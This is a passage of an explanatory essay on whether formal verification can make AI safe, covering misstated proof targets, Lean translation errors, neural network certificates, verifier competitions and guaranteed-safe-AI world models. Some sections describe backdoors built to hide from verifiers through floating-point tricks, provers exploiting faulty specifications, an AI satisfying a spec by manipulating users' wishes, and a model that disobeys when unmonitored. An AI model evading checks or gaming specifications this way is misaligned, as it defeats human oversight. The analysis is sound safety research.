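Sometimes a problem has several reasonable readings. DeepMind's prover AlphaProof Nexus settled nine Lean statements taken from seven Erdős problems, but Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, count only four of the seven as unambiguously resolved. Problem 741 depends on the "density" of a set, roughly the share of whole numbers that belong to it. For some sets this share never approaches a single value as one counts further, so mathematicians also define an upper and a lower density. The prover disproved the statement for exact density and proved it for upper density. The version for lower density is still open.

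Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, measured the problem on a larger scale, using ordinary mathematical prose instead of Lean. They ran an AI agent on all 700 Erdős problems then listed as open. Experts graded 200 promising answers and found 63 technically correct, but only 13 of these answered the question Erdős had meant to ask. In most of the other 50, the agent had misunderstood a technical term, such as which of two kinds of convolution the problem meant. In a few cases, the website listing the problems or Erdős himself had made the mistake. For problem 75, the website had copied the wording accurately from one of Erdős's papers, and the agent solved the non-trivial problem it described. Outside experts then pointed out that the paper's wording was wrong.

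Misstatements are common among solved problems partly because they often make a problem easier. Suppose 100 of 1,000 problems are misstated in a way that makes them easy, and a prover solves 80% of those but only 2% of the 900 correctly stated ones. It will solve 80 misstated problems and 18 correctly stated ones, so about four-fifths of the problems it solves will be misstated. The same could happen if a company asked an AI to prove that the company's system is safe and kept revising the specification until a proof succeeded.

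Translation into Lean adds further errors. The maintainers of Formal Conjectures have fixed 291 faulty statements. In 48% of them the translator misrepresented the original, for instance by dropping a hypothesis, and in 35% they overlooked how Lean represents something. One definition required every coefficient of a polynomial to be odd. But in Lean, 3x + 1 also has coefficients for x², x³ and every higher power, and these are all zero, which is even. So no polynomial met the definition, and any claim about "all polynomials with odd coefficients" would have been true.

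Experts in both Lean and mathematics review every statement added to the library, but an audit of 100 statements from an early release found at least 14 that did not match the original. Seven were slightly different problems that were at least as hard, four were impossible to prove, and three were weaker than intended. In a safety specification, the weaker statements would be the dangerous ones, because a valid proof of them would guarantee less than people thought.

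AI systems are getting better at this translation. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) tested several on 227 statements from university textbooks. An agent built on GPT-5.2 produced valid Lean for 87.2% of them, but two AI judges accepted only 57.7% as faithful, and human reviewers confirmed most of the rejections. Of 54 rejected translations from two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, a review found real errors in only four, and the judge was wrong about most of the others.

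Checking that a translation compiles can make it less faithful. Zhang and colleagues found that letting the GPT-5.2 agent see Lean's error messages greatly increased the share of valid statements, but nearly half of the gain came from statements that failed the faithfulness test. *LeanSide* (2026) reports a similar effect in a system for checking students' proofs, which experts judged had changed the meaning of 2% of correct steps and 18% of incorrect ones. Often the system had silently corrected a small mistake that Lean would not accept, such as multiplying matrices of incompatible sizes. If someone asks a tool like this to verify a contradictory or dangerous requirement, it might silently verify a more sensible one instead.

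Famous problems have an advantage over safety specifications because many people have read them. Formal Conjectures already contained Lean statements of the Jacobian conjecture and the Navier–Stokes problem when AI systems settled them, so nobody could adapt the statements to fit the proofs. In *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* (Rute, 2025), another discussion among Lean users, Timothy Chow argued that checking whether a Lean statement matches the original is considerably harder for an obscure lemma in someone's paper. A specification written for one company's AI system would be more like the obscure lemma.

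### Harm and human wishes

In 2021 Quinn Dougherty, who was assessing whether specialists in formal verification could reduce the risks from AI, described three possibilities for specifying the safety of an advanced AI system. Safety is formally specifiable if people can write it down mathematically and turn it into something a computer can check. It is informally specifiable if they can state it in mathematical or philosophical terms but not in a form that verification tools can use. It is nonspecifiable if nobody will ever manage to write it down.

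Formal verification helps only if safety is formally specifiable. Dougherty was pessimistic about this, but conceded that the line between formal and informal specification may depend on the available tools, since a specification that takes ten times as much work to check is useless in practice. He wanted people who favour specification to describe a disaster that would depend on whether a program met its specification. If the danger is the accumulated effect of many systems that behave slightly badly, more precise implementation may not prevent it.

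Dougherty's categories are more useful for individual properties than for safety as a whole. One such property is that a program never writes outside its own memory. If that memory starts at position 5,000 and has 1,000 cells, every write must go to a position from 5,000 to 5,999. The formal model already contains memory cells and writes, so the property needs almost no interpretation. It is formally specifiable, and engineers verify it routinely.

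"Causes no harm" is much harder to specify, because harm is a comparison and people disagree about what to compare with. Suppose a patient's pain is 5 on a scale of 10. Without treatment it will rise to 8, the usual treatment would reduce it to 3, and a medical AI chooses a treatment that leaves it at 6. The AI has harmed the patient compared with their earlier state or the usual treatment, but helped them compared with no treatment. Whoever writes the specification must choose one of these baselines, and each gives bad results in some cases. Comparing with the patient's earlier state forbids most surgery, at least if the comparison is made soon after the operation. Comparing with what would have happened anyway excuses an AI that helps a poisoner if another poisoner was ready to act.

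A definition also has to specify how far into the future to look, how to weigh a small harm to many people against a large harm to one, and whether a tiny risk of death counts. These are moral questions, and writing the answers in Lean does not make them correct. Even if everyone accepted a definition, somebody would still have to predict which actions meet it.

Specifying that an AI "does what people want" avoids listing harms, but it requires knowing whose wishes count and what to do when they conflict. Suppose three people rank three plans from best to worst. One ranks them A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Whichever plan the AI chooses, a majority would have preferred the same alternative.

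People's wishes also change, and an AI can influence them. If the specification requires users to be satisfied with the result, an AI could meet it by persuading them to want less, much as the search program could meet its specification by writing the value into the list. Requiring the program to leave the list unchanged fixes that problem. But an AI system that talks to people can't leave their wishes unchanged, and nobody has a formal test that separates informing someone from manipulating them. MIRI thought friendliness was much harder to specify than security for a similar reason, which is that specifying it involves a lot of philosophy and "humans are notoriously bad at philosophy".

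Researchers can still choose a formal definition of alignment and prove theorems about it, and some have. These theorems apply to the definition, and researchers need a separate argument to show that the definition captures what people want.

### Working with imperfect specifications

One common reply is to specify only narrow prohibitions. An engineer doesn't need a theory of human welfare to require that a drug pump never exceed a certain dose, or that a DNA synthesiser never make any sequence on a list of known pathogens. These rules are useful because people can read them and often prove that a design obeys them. But a synthesiser that obeys its rule could still make a new pathogen, or harmless-looking fragments that someone joins together later. A pump that never delivers any drug also meets its rule, just as lean-zip's theorem would hold for a program that compressed nothing. Prohibitions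 work best against dangers that people can name in advance, and a highly capable AI system might find others.

Another option is to keep several candidate specifications and require the system to satisfy all of them. If one is too weak, another may still exclude the dangerous behaviour. Formal Conjectures similarly encourages contributors to add alternative versions of ambiguous problems. This takes little effort for mathematical statements, but a machine has to act, and the rules may conflict. When a patient has appendicitis, a rule against making them worse in the next hour forbids the operation, while a rule against giving less than the usual treatment requires it. Someone must then decide which rule takes priority. Specifications written by the same people are also likely to omit the same things, just as all of Naur's early readers seem to have overlooked the last word.

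Specifications can also be tested against examples. For a sorting program, a tester would check that the specification accepts 1, 3, 3 as the output for 3, 1, 3 and rejects both the empty list and 1, 1, 3. Gerhart later recommended looking for the shortest absurd program that satisfies a specification, which would have exposed the square full of zeros. More than a third of the entries in Formal Conjectures are tests and basic facts that check whether its definitions behave as expected. Its maintainers also run AI provers on the open problems, and most of the resulting proofs and disproofs reveal faulty statements. The provers' tendency to exploit such faults makes their successes misleading, but it also makes them useful for finding errors before people rely on a specification.

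Developers of an AI system could do this too, by having another AI search for behaviour that meets the specification and asking people whether they would accept it. This is probably the most practical of these remedies, but it covers only the examples the search finds, and it depends on people recognising a bad one. Anybody can see that an empty list is not a sorted version of 3, 1, 3. People would find it much harder to judge a ten-year economic plan that satisfied every written condition, especially if the plan's author was better at economics than they were.

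## What can be proved about a trained neural network

Nobody has written a specification for most of what a neural network does, so people cannot yet argue about whether that specification is right.

A neural network takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in an image, and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers by weights, adds up the products and applies a simple function, often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The code for this fits in a few pages, and engineers could prove it correct with the methods used for CompCert and seL4.

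A theorem about the code that runs a neural network would be of little use, because the same code can run a network that reads road signs and a network full of random numbers. The network's behavior depends on its weights, also called parameters, which a training process adjusts until the outputs fit a large set of examples. A proof about a binary search can follow the programmer's reasoning, because every line is there for a reason, but nobody had a reason for setting a particular weight to 0.0137. Developers also tend to use training for exactly those tasks that they can't specify, such as recognizing cats, where no one has a formal definition of which grids of pixels show a cat.

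### Local robustness

Researchers have partly avoided this problem by proving a property that refers only to the network's own answers. Let f be a network that gives each possible label a score, and let y(x) be the label with the highest score for the input x. The network is locally robust at x within distance r if

y(x′) = y(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r.

The distance ‖x′ − x‖ is usually the largest change to any single number in the input. For an image, r might allow the brightness of each pixel to change by one step on a scale from 0 to 255. People would not notice such a change, but attackers can often find one that makes a network mislabel the image. A proof of local robustness, which researchers call a certificate, shows that no such change to x alters the label. It doesn't show that the label is right, because a network that labels every image "cat" is also robust everywhere.

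A network with two inputs and one output is enough to show how such a proof works:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 1.

A positive output means class A. At the input (1, 0) the output is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so the label is A. If each coordinate can change by up to 0.1, x₁ lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and x₂ between −0.1 and 0.1, so x₁ − x₂ and x₁ + x₂ both lie between 0.8 and 1.2. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged, so the output is at least 0.8 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. This short calculation proves that the label is A for all of the infinitely many inputs in that range. The method is called interval bound propagation, and it works the same way through any number of layers.

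If each input may move by 0.3, each of the two sums can be as low as 0.4, and the bound becomes 0.4 + 0.4 − 1 = −0.2. The method fails because it can't rule out a negative output, even though the label never changes in this region. The two sums can't both be 0.4 at once, because x₁ − x₂ reaches 0.4 only when x₂ is 0.3, and x₁ + x₂ reaches it only when x₂ is −0.3. Both sums stay positive throughout the region, so x₂ cancels out and the output equals 2x₁ − 1, whose true minimum is 2 × 0.7 − 1 = 0.4.

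Interval bounds over-approximate the network's outputs, so they are sound but not complete. Around this input, they prove that the label holds at every distance below 0.25, although it actually holds at every distance below 0.5.

A verifier can get a tighter bound by carrying formulas through the network instead of intervals, so that x₂ can cancel. It can also split the region. If x₂ lies between 0 and 0.3, then x₁ − x₂ is at least 0.4 and x₁ + x₂ is at least 0.7, so the output is at least 0.1. The other half gives the same bound by symmetry, which proves the label for the whole region. The best current verifiers combine this splitting, called branch and bound, with the formulas.

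The computation needed for splitting can grow quickly. Verifiers often split on whether the input to a given ReLU is positive or negative, and if 300 of these inputs could be either, there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations, about 2 followed by 90 zeros. A good verifier avoids checking most of them, but probably no method can always do so. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) cites a 2017 proof by Guy Katz and colleagues that the problem is NP-hard. A fast method for every network would therefore also solve a vast family of problems that computer scientists believe have no fast general solution. For this reason, verifiers for large networks usually give up completeness and keep soundness.

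### The networks in the competition

Since 2020, researchers have compared their verifiers in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports that the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The table gives its results on six groups of problems.

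| Task | Parameters | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a drone's controller | 275 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Classifying sentences | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Collision advice for aircraft | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Labelling images with a small transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Labelling images in 100 categories | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Labelling photographs with VGG-16 | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

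The properties checked on the aircraft networks come closest to a real safety specification. Each network takes five numbers that describe the positions and movements of two aircraft, and recommends either a turn or no turn. One of the ten properties is roughly that the network must not report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and flying towards it. This property covers a range of situations, not only inputs close to one example, and an engineer can judge whether it is sensible. When researchers first verified these networks, some of the problems took days and others never finished. Three tools can now solve all 186 problems with a limit of about two minutes per problem.

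Other properties in the competition are similarly concrete. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe networks that predict how long an aircraft part will last. Their predictions should move in one direction as certain sensor readings rise. Other networks estimate the flow of power through an electricity grid, and their estimates must respect the grid's physical limits. Most of the remaining problems concern local robustness.

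The size of VGG-16 makes verification look more scalable than it is. Some of its 18 problems allow only a single pixel to change, so most of the network's ReLUs stay on or stay off for every allowed input. The competition's small transformers were much harder to verify, although they have only two or three layers and VGG-16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters. Today's language models are also transformers. Another verifier, ACT, got credit for all 200 transformer problems, but a tool that always answered "proved" would have done just as well, because the problems' designers had removed nearly every image for which they could find a counterexample. The organisers marked ten of ACT's answers to other problems as wrong.

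The competition's organisers also marked one of the winner's answers as wrong, along with 94 from NeuralSAT, which came fourth. For now, the competition accepts a verifier's result that a property holds unless another tool finds a counterexample. Some researchers have built network verifiers that produce proofs for a separate program to check, much as a kernel does in a proof assistant, and the organisers hope to require such proofs eventually.

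AI has made verification tools much easier to write. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 problems with no wrong answers, and its developers built it in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code. More tools of this quality will speed up verification, but the problem will still be NP-hard.

Training can make a network easier to verify, but much less accurate. Ladner and colleagues describe networks trained to be provably robust on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten categories. When each pixel could change by 2 steps out of 255, the smaller of two networks labelled 83.5% of images correctly, and for 66.0% the verifier could also prove that no such change would alter the correct label. When each pixel could change by 8 steps, the figures fell to 57.2% and 35.5%. Networks trained in the ordinary way label well over 90% of these images correctly.

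### Language models

Leading companies no longer publish the sizes of their models, but OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters in 2020. That is more than 1,000 times as many as VGG-16 and over two million times as many as the transformers in the competition. The link between words and meaning may be a worse obstacle than size. A small change to an image's pixel values usually leaves its meaning alone, but inserting "not" into an instruction should completely change a language model's response. A paraphrase should leave the response unchanged even if it shares no words with the original.

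The sentence classifier in the table shows what researchers do instead. Its designers wanted to verify that a network recognises when someone asks a chatbot whether it is a robot, and they did the same for medical questions. They generated variations of a sentence with the same meaning and used a separate language model, Sentence-BERT, to turn each variation into a list of numbers. They then drew the smallest box containing these lists and used the verifier to check whether the classifier gives the same answer everywhere in the box. A proof may not cover a new paraphrase, because the paraphrase may fall outside the box. If the verifier finds a point in the box where the answer changes, the failure may be harmless, because that point may not correspond to any sentence. The proof also does not cover Sentence-BERT, which is far larger than the 4,000-parameter classifier.

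A proof could instead try to cover all possible inputs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-word prompts. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that any sound verifier that can only run the model and read its outputs must, in the worst case, try every one. A verifier that examines the weights can sometimes avoid this, but only if the set of inputs has a compact mathematical description, such as all strings that match a certain pattern.

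The same work considers a Lipschitz bound, a global limit on how sharply a network's output can respond to changes in its input. Such a bound would make certification easier. But to follow an algorithm, the model has to concentrate on one crucial word and ignore the rest, and the bound would prevent it from doing so.

Researchers have certified some internal parts of real language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies bounds to GPT-2, a 12-layer OpenAI model from 2019 with 124 million parameters. The bounds cover attention, the mechanism that determines how strongly each word influences the processing of another. They hold for small changes around a few given inputs, in the first or second layer. A researcher can use them to confirm that a finding about one attention head still holds under those changes, but they don't limit what GPT-2 will write.

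### When the arithmetic differs

Verifiers usually treat a network as a function of real numbers, as the example above did, but computers use floating-point numbers, which keep only a limited number of digits. In the common 64-bit format, 2⁵³ + 1 rounds back to 2⁵³. The sum 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ therefore comes out as 0 if the computer works from left to right, but as 1 if it subtracts before adding the 1.

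In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) used floating-point errors against verifiers. They took an existing network that a supposedly complete verifier had declared robust around certain inputs, and found nearby inputs that changed the label. They also built networks that made an incomplete verifier give wrong results. Zombori and colleagues (2021) attacked the optimisation software that some verifiers rely on, and showed how to hide from the verifier a backdoor, which is a mechanism that changes the network's behaviour when something triggers it.

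These attacks exploited mistakes in the verifiers' arithmetic, which better programming can fix. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, found a problem that remains even if the verifier handles the real-valued network perfectly. The answers of the network people use depend on the precision of the numbers and the order of the additions, so it is a different mathematical object from the one verified. The binary search overflow came from a similar mismatch between the proof and the running program, but here an attacker can exploit the mismatch deliberately.

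Their simplest attack adds a neuron that computes 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴. The result is 1 in 64-bit arithmetic and 0 in 32-bit arithmetic, so the neuron detects which format the computer is using. They connected it to a backdoor in a network that reads handwritten digits. The network was right 98.11% of the time in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% of the time in 32-bit arithmetic.

Other versions detect the order of addition. One was right 0.11% of the time when a graphics processor handled one image at a time, and 98.11% when the same processor handled ten at once. Szász and colleagues tested ten verifier set-ups, including an earlier version of α,β-CROWN. All ten missed both the backdoor that depended on precision and the hardest of those that depended on order. The order-dependent one never activated in any of the eight computing environments they tried, but a sound verifier should still have allowed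 for it.

Someone deliberately built these networks to deceive, and a network trained without that intent is unlikely to contain such a detector. But smaller discrepancies occur without an attacker. Kaulen and colleagues found that some counterexamples from the 2025 competition violated the specification on one machine and satisfied it on another. The next year's organisers specified the exact software for checking counterexamples and stopped treating borderline ones as evidence against another tool's proof.

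Szász and colleagues suggest verifying a network for one fixed environment, using the same precision, rounding and order of operations as the machine that will run it. That seems feasible for a controller on a dedicated chip in an aircraft. It would be much harder in a data centre, where the order of additions can change from one run to the next.

### Valid certificates for wrong labels

A certificate can also mislead even when its arithmetic is correct. In the two-input network, the point (0.2, 0) has an output of −0.6, so the network labels it as not in class A. If each input moves by up to 0.1, the output is at most 0.4 + 0.4 − 1 = −0.2, so this label also has a valid certificate. Suppose an attacker moves from (1, 0) to (0.2, 0), and a person would see no important difference between the two points. The network's label is then wrong, even though the certificate correctly shows that it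 is robust to changes of up to 0.1 in each input.

*Breaking certified defenses* (2020) presents the "Shadow Attack", which alters real images in ways that are large when measured pixel by pixel but hard to see. The altered images lie well outside the certified distance from the originals. The network mislabels them, and the certificates for the wrong labels look as strong as those for genuine images. The paper stresses that these certificates are still valid. Each shows that no image near the altered one gets a different label, which is true because the altered image is deep inside the region of the wrong label.

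*Et Tu Certifications* (2023) shows that certificates can help an attacker. If a certificate guarantees that the label won't change within a certain distance of an input, an attacker need not search there. An attack that uses this information found the smallest successful change to the input 74% more often than comparable attacks, and its typical change was over 10% smaller.

These are specification errors. People wanted the label to stay the same for all images that look alike, but the theorem covers all images whose pixels differ by at most r. Increasing r doesn't solve this, because a region large enough to include every harmless change in lighting would also include images of other things.

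### Proofs that use an explanation

Proofs of local robustness treat the network's weights as arbitrary numbers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what algorithm the weights carry out, and a good explanation of it might shorten a proof, as a loop invariant does for a program.

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) reports proofs of accuracy for small transformers trained to pick the largest of several numbers. If the input is four numbers, each from 0 to 63, running the network on all 64⁴ inputs, about 16.8 million, proves exactly how accurate it is. This proof requires no understanding of how the network works, but its length grows exponentially with the length of the input, which makes it infeasible for a language model.

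Suppose the network pays most attention to the largest number and copies it to the output. A proof can then check separately that larger numbers attract more attention than smaller ones and that the network copies each number correctly. There are only 64² = 4,096 pairs of numbers to compare. The proof must also bound everything the explanation leaves out, so it gives a lower limit on accuracy instead of the exact figure.

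*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method, in which researchers turn an explanation of a network into a program that takes the network's weights and returns a worst-case bound on its performance. They want a short calculation and a bound close to the network's actual performance. If the explanation is wrong, the bound still holds but will probably be too weak to be useful. This makes the method a good test of explanations, because correct ones can otherwise be hard to tell from ones that are only plausible. Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025) developed the method further.

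Gross and colleagues found that understanding a network better led to shorter proofs. But their networks had a single layer and lacked components that every large language model has. They could also shorten the part of the proof about copying only slightly. The main obstacle was "structureless errors", their term for small deviations from the explanation that have no pattern to exploit.

A proof has to assume that such errors combine in the worst possible way. If there are 100 errors, each up to 0.01 in either direction, they could add up to 1, and the proof fails if the correct answer leads by only 0.5. If the errors are unrelated, they mostly cancel, and their total is typically about 0.1 or less. The network is then almost certainly right, but that isn't enough for a proof. The worst cases also compound over many layers, since each layer's errors feed into the next.

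### Estimates without certainty

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, wants to make that kind of "almost certainly" precise. Its work builds on how mathematicians often form opinions about statements they can't prove. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives the example of Paul Erdős and Stanisław Ulam, who argued in 1971 that Fermat's Last Theorem was probably true, more than twenty years before anyone proved it.

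Fermat's Last Theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ is never an nth power when a, b and n are positive whole numbers and n is greater than 2. A rough heuristic argument for it estimates how many solutions to expect. There are about N² pairs of numbers around size N, and each gives a sum around size Nⁿ. Only about one in Nⁿ⁻¹ numbers of that size is an nth power. If the sums are no more likely than other numbers to be nth powers, one expects about N² / Nⁿ⁻¹ = N³⁻ⁿ solutions. For n = 2 this grows with N, and there are infinitely many solutions, such as 3² + 4² = 5². For n = 4 and above it shrinks fast enough that one expects few solutions or none. For n = 3 it stays the same each time N doubles, which suggests that solutions should keep turning up. There are none, because cubes have a structure that the argument leaves out.

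*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), from ARC, proposes a general principle behind such reasoning, that two quantities should be treated as unrelated until someone gives an argument that they are related. It defines a "heuristic estimator" as a procedure that takes a mathematical quantity and a set of arguments about it and returns a best guess. Unlike the conclusion of a valid proof, this guess can change when new arguments are added.

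Suppose each input of the two-input network can move by up to 0.3, with all values equally likely. If x₁ − x₂ and x₁ + x₂ were independent, the output would be negative in about one in 2,000 cases. Interval bounds can't rule out a wrong label here, but this estimate already suggests that one is rare. The estimate drops to zero once it accounts for the fact that x₂ cancels.

ARC mainly hopes to apply this to neural networks, where the errors that ruin a compact proof might affect an estimate only slightly. An estimator could also help with failures too rare to find by testing, since a million random tests will probably miss a failure that happens once in a billion. Gross and colleagues suggest such heuristic guarantees as a way around the obstacle they found.

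In 2022, ARC left open the problem of finding an estimator with all the properties it wanted. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) explores one of these properties, that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If it can predict that an estimate is too low, it should already have raised that estimate.

The presumption of independence is also riskier for an AI system than for whole numbers. A backdoor works because several parts of a network act together when a trigger appears. Until someone finds the trigger, no one can give the estimator an argument that these parts are related, so it may treat a deliberate arrangement as an unlikely coincidence. The estimate is therefore least reliable when a person or the training process has produced a hidden pattern.

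### Whether these properties concern goals

Local robustness has almost no bearing on what an AI system pursues. A perfectly robust model can give harmful advice, and it will give the same advice when the question changes slightly.

The aircraft properties are more relevant because they prohibit certain actions over a whole range of situations. One can prove them without asking what the network is "trying" to do. They depend on inputs with a fixed physical meaning, such as a distance or a speed, and on an output that is dangerous or safe by itself. Nobody can define a similar range of inputs that covers all the requests to a language model that would lead to harm, for the same reasons that harm is hard to specify.

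Compact proofs use a network's internal structure, but so far their theorems have been about its accuracy rather than its goals. Measuring accuracy requires already knowing the right answer for each input. The theorems also cover only a stated set of inputs. Two models could behave identically on every input in that set even though one of them stops following instructions when it finds evidence that nobody is monitoring it, as long as the set contains no such evidence. Both models would then have the same accuracy on the set, and no theorem about that accuracy could distinguish them.

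A theorem about goals would need a formal definition of what it means for a set of weights to pursue something, which interpretability research may one day provide. A compact proof might then show that the mechanism matching this definition controls the model's behaviour, and a heuristic estimator might give the probability that it doesn't. Faster verifiers would not remove the need for this definition, because they can only check a property that somebody has already written down. Several proposals for provably safe AI therefore leave the network unverified and check its outputs instead.

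## Whether the world can be modelled well enough

Checking an AI system's outputs avoids having to verify its billions of weights, but it still requires predicting what each output will do in the world. This takes a world model, which is a formal model of the system's environment. People were arguing about whether a proof can rely on such a model long before anyone proposed one for AI.

### The moon over Greenland

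On 5 October 1960 the American early-warning station at Thule, in Greenland, reported a large Soviet missile attack. The moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar signals. Nobody launched a counter-attack, partly because the system was new and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York.

In *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), Brian Cantwell Smith, a computer scientist at Xerox, asked whether a proof of correctness would have stopped a missile-warning system from mistaking the rising moon for an attack. He concluded that it would not. Engineers start with a model of the problem and base both the specification and the program on it. A proof shows that the program and the specification agree. If the model contains missiles but no moon, the proof can succeed and the alarm will still go off at moonrise. Smith wanted computer scientists to call such results "relative consistency"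 instead of correctness. Logicians have a precise theory of how formal descriptions relate to models, but in Smith's view nobody had a theory of how models relate to the world.

Every model has to leave things out, or it would be too complicated to use. These omissions can cause problems when a machine acts on the model. Some traffic lights detect waiting vehicles by the metal in them, so they don't detect bicycles. Smith once saw a light turn green for the cross traffic while a slow tractor was still in the middle of the junction. A simulation based on the same model can't reveal such omissions. Engineers usually discover them by using the system in the real world, but nobody could test a defence against nuclear attack that way.

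Smith was concerned with everything outside the computer. Models of that are usually much worse than models of the computer's own circuits, which were the subject of Fetzer's argument three years later.

In *Limiting Program Verification* (1996), Ladkin replied that Smith had confused two ways of simplifying. A wind-tunnel model differs in some respects from the real aircraft, so a conclusion about the model may be false of the aircraft. But a description can leave things out without being false. For example, "the jacket is red" can be true even though it doesn't mention the jacket's size. Some requirements, such as the one for Ladkin's greatest-common-divisor program, don't involve an approximate model.

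Ladkin conceded that missile warnings and automatic drug dispensers are harder cases, in which nobody can establish precisely that the system will do what its users intend. Most of the dangers people fear from AI are like missile warnings in this respect. But the strongest argument for proofs about the physical world relies on the distinction between leaving something out of a model and getting it wrong.

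### Two proposals

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, want powerful hardware to run only programs that come with a proof of safety. They build on proof-carrying code, which George Necula developed in the 1990s. Each program comes with a proof that it meets a specification, and the computer checks the proof before running the program. Finding the proof may be very difficult, but checking it takes little computation, and the user doesn't have to trust whoever wrote it.

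Tegmark and Omohundro would extend this to graphics processors, drones, DNA synthesisers and the factories that make them. Each device would contain secure hardware that refuses to act without a valid proof. An AI could write programs and proofs but not the proof checker. Tegmark and Omohundro expect most of the programs to be ordinary code rather than neural networks. A neural network would learn how to do a task, and other AI tools would then turn what it learned into code that is easier to verify.

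Tegmark and Omohundro argue that however intelligent an AI becomes, "it can't do what is provably impossible". No AI can prove a false mathematical statement, for example. But when the claim is about a physical event, the proof shows only that the event is impossible in the model. In 1960, a US missile-warning radar mistook the rising moon for an attack, which would have been impossible in a model that left out the moon. Tegmark and Omohundro write that physical and social systems can be "precisely modeled as formal systems", but they list bounding the errors of such models as an unsolved problem.

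*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of approaches with three components. A world model predicts how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a guarantee that the AI, or a particular output, meets the specification according to the world model. For example, an AI might propose a schedule for a country's power stations. The world model would predict the flow of electricity, and the specification would forbid overloaded lines. The verifier would have to approve the schedule before anyone used it, but nobody would need to understand how the AI produced it.

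The guarantee need not be a plain yes or no. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10, which runs from no guarantee at all to a proof short enough for people to read. The main kinds of guarantee look like this for the power grid:

| Kind of assurance | What the operator would learn |
|---|---|
| Testing | No line overloaded in a million simulated hours |
| Converging estimate | The estimated risk approaches the true one as the computer runs for longer, but it may still be too low today |
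| Sound probability bound | The chance of an overload in the next hour is at most one in a million |
| Yes-or-no proof | No line will overload |

Dalrymple and colleagues count only the top three grades as strong guarantees, which excludes testing and estimates that converge at an unknown rate. But even the strongest proof holds only relative to the world model, so a one-in-a-million bound doesn't cover falling trees unless the model includes them.

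The world model therefore has to cover every future effect that matters to the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues grade world models too, from trained simulators that nobody can interpret, to models that human experts have fully checked, to models proved consistent with the laws of physics.

### Bounds instead of predictions

Andrew Dickson, a critic of both proposals, argued that nobody can build such models for the dangers that matter most. Physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of formal rules from which a computer could derive what will happen. Even with perfect rules, a prediction would need detailed measurements of the starting conditions, such as the state of a particular human body. Dickson's example of what verification can do is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers verified properties of its onboard software but proved nothing about the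 landing.

Dalrymple and colleagues make a good case that existing physical theories seem to be completely accurate under the conditions in which present-day AI systems operate, and that a specification can require the system to stay within those conditions. They acknowledge that the calculations would be immense. Gaps in fundamental physics are therefore probably a smaller problem than the amount of computation and measurement needed to apply known physics to a hospital or a city.

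Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that a model can be accurate without being exact. Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 proposal, gives the example of a model that predicts only that a temperature will be below 50 degrees. The prediction is right whether the temperature is 20 or 49. Such a model is a sound over-approximation, which means it includes every outcome that can happen and possibly some that can't.

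Suppose a chemical tank must stay below 50 degrees. A controller reads the thermometer once a minute and switches the heater off whenever the reading is 45 or more. The engineers assume that the thermometer is accurate to within 1 degree, that the heater warms the tank by at most 2 degrees a minute, and that leftover heat adds at most 1 degree after the heater goes off. If the heater is on after a check, the reading was below 45, so the true temperature was below 46 and will still be below 48 by the next check. If the controller then switches the heater off, leftover heat can take the tank no higher than 49.

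The engineers need to know that the tank starts out cool, but they don't need its exact temperature, how full it is or what the weather is like. Ammann's reply therefore answers Dickson's point about starting conditions, at least when a few limits on those conditions are enough to rule out harm.

The proof applies to the real tank only if those limits are right. If a contaminant sets off a reaction that heats the tank by 10 degrees a minute, the proof is useless. The engineers could allow for 10 degrees a minute from the start, but then the tank might reach 57 and the proof would fail. To fix this, they would have to switch the heater off at 38, and the plant might produce less. If they set the limits wide enough, the only controller they could prove safe would be one that never turns the heater on. Wider limits make a model safer to rely on, but they also rule out more of the useful things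 a machine could do.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who had given a talk called "Formal Verification is Overrated", replied under Ammann's post that it was "risible" to claim that useful sound over-approximations are feasible. His dismissal is too strong as a general statement, since engineers use such over-approximations to design ordinary machines. He complains more convincingly that advocates talk about closed, well-understood settings when they discuss whether guarantees are feasible, but about powerful general AI when they explain why the world needs them.

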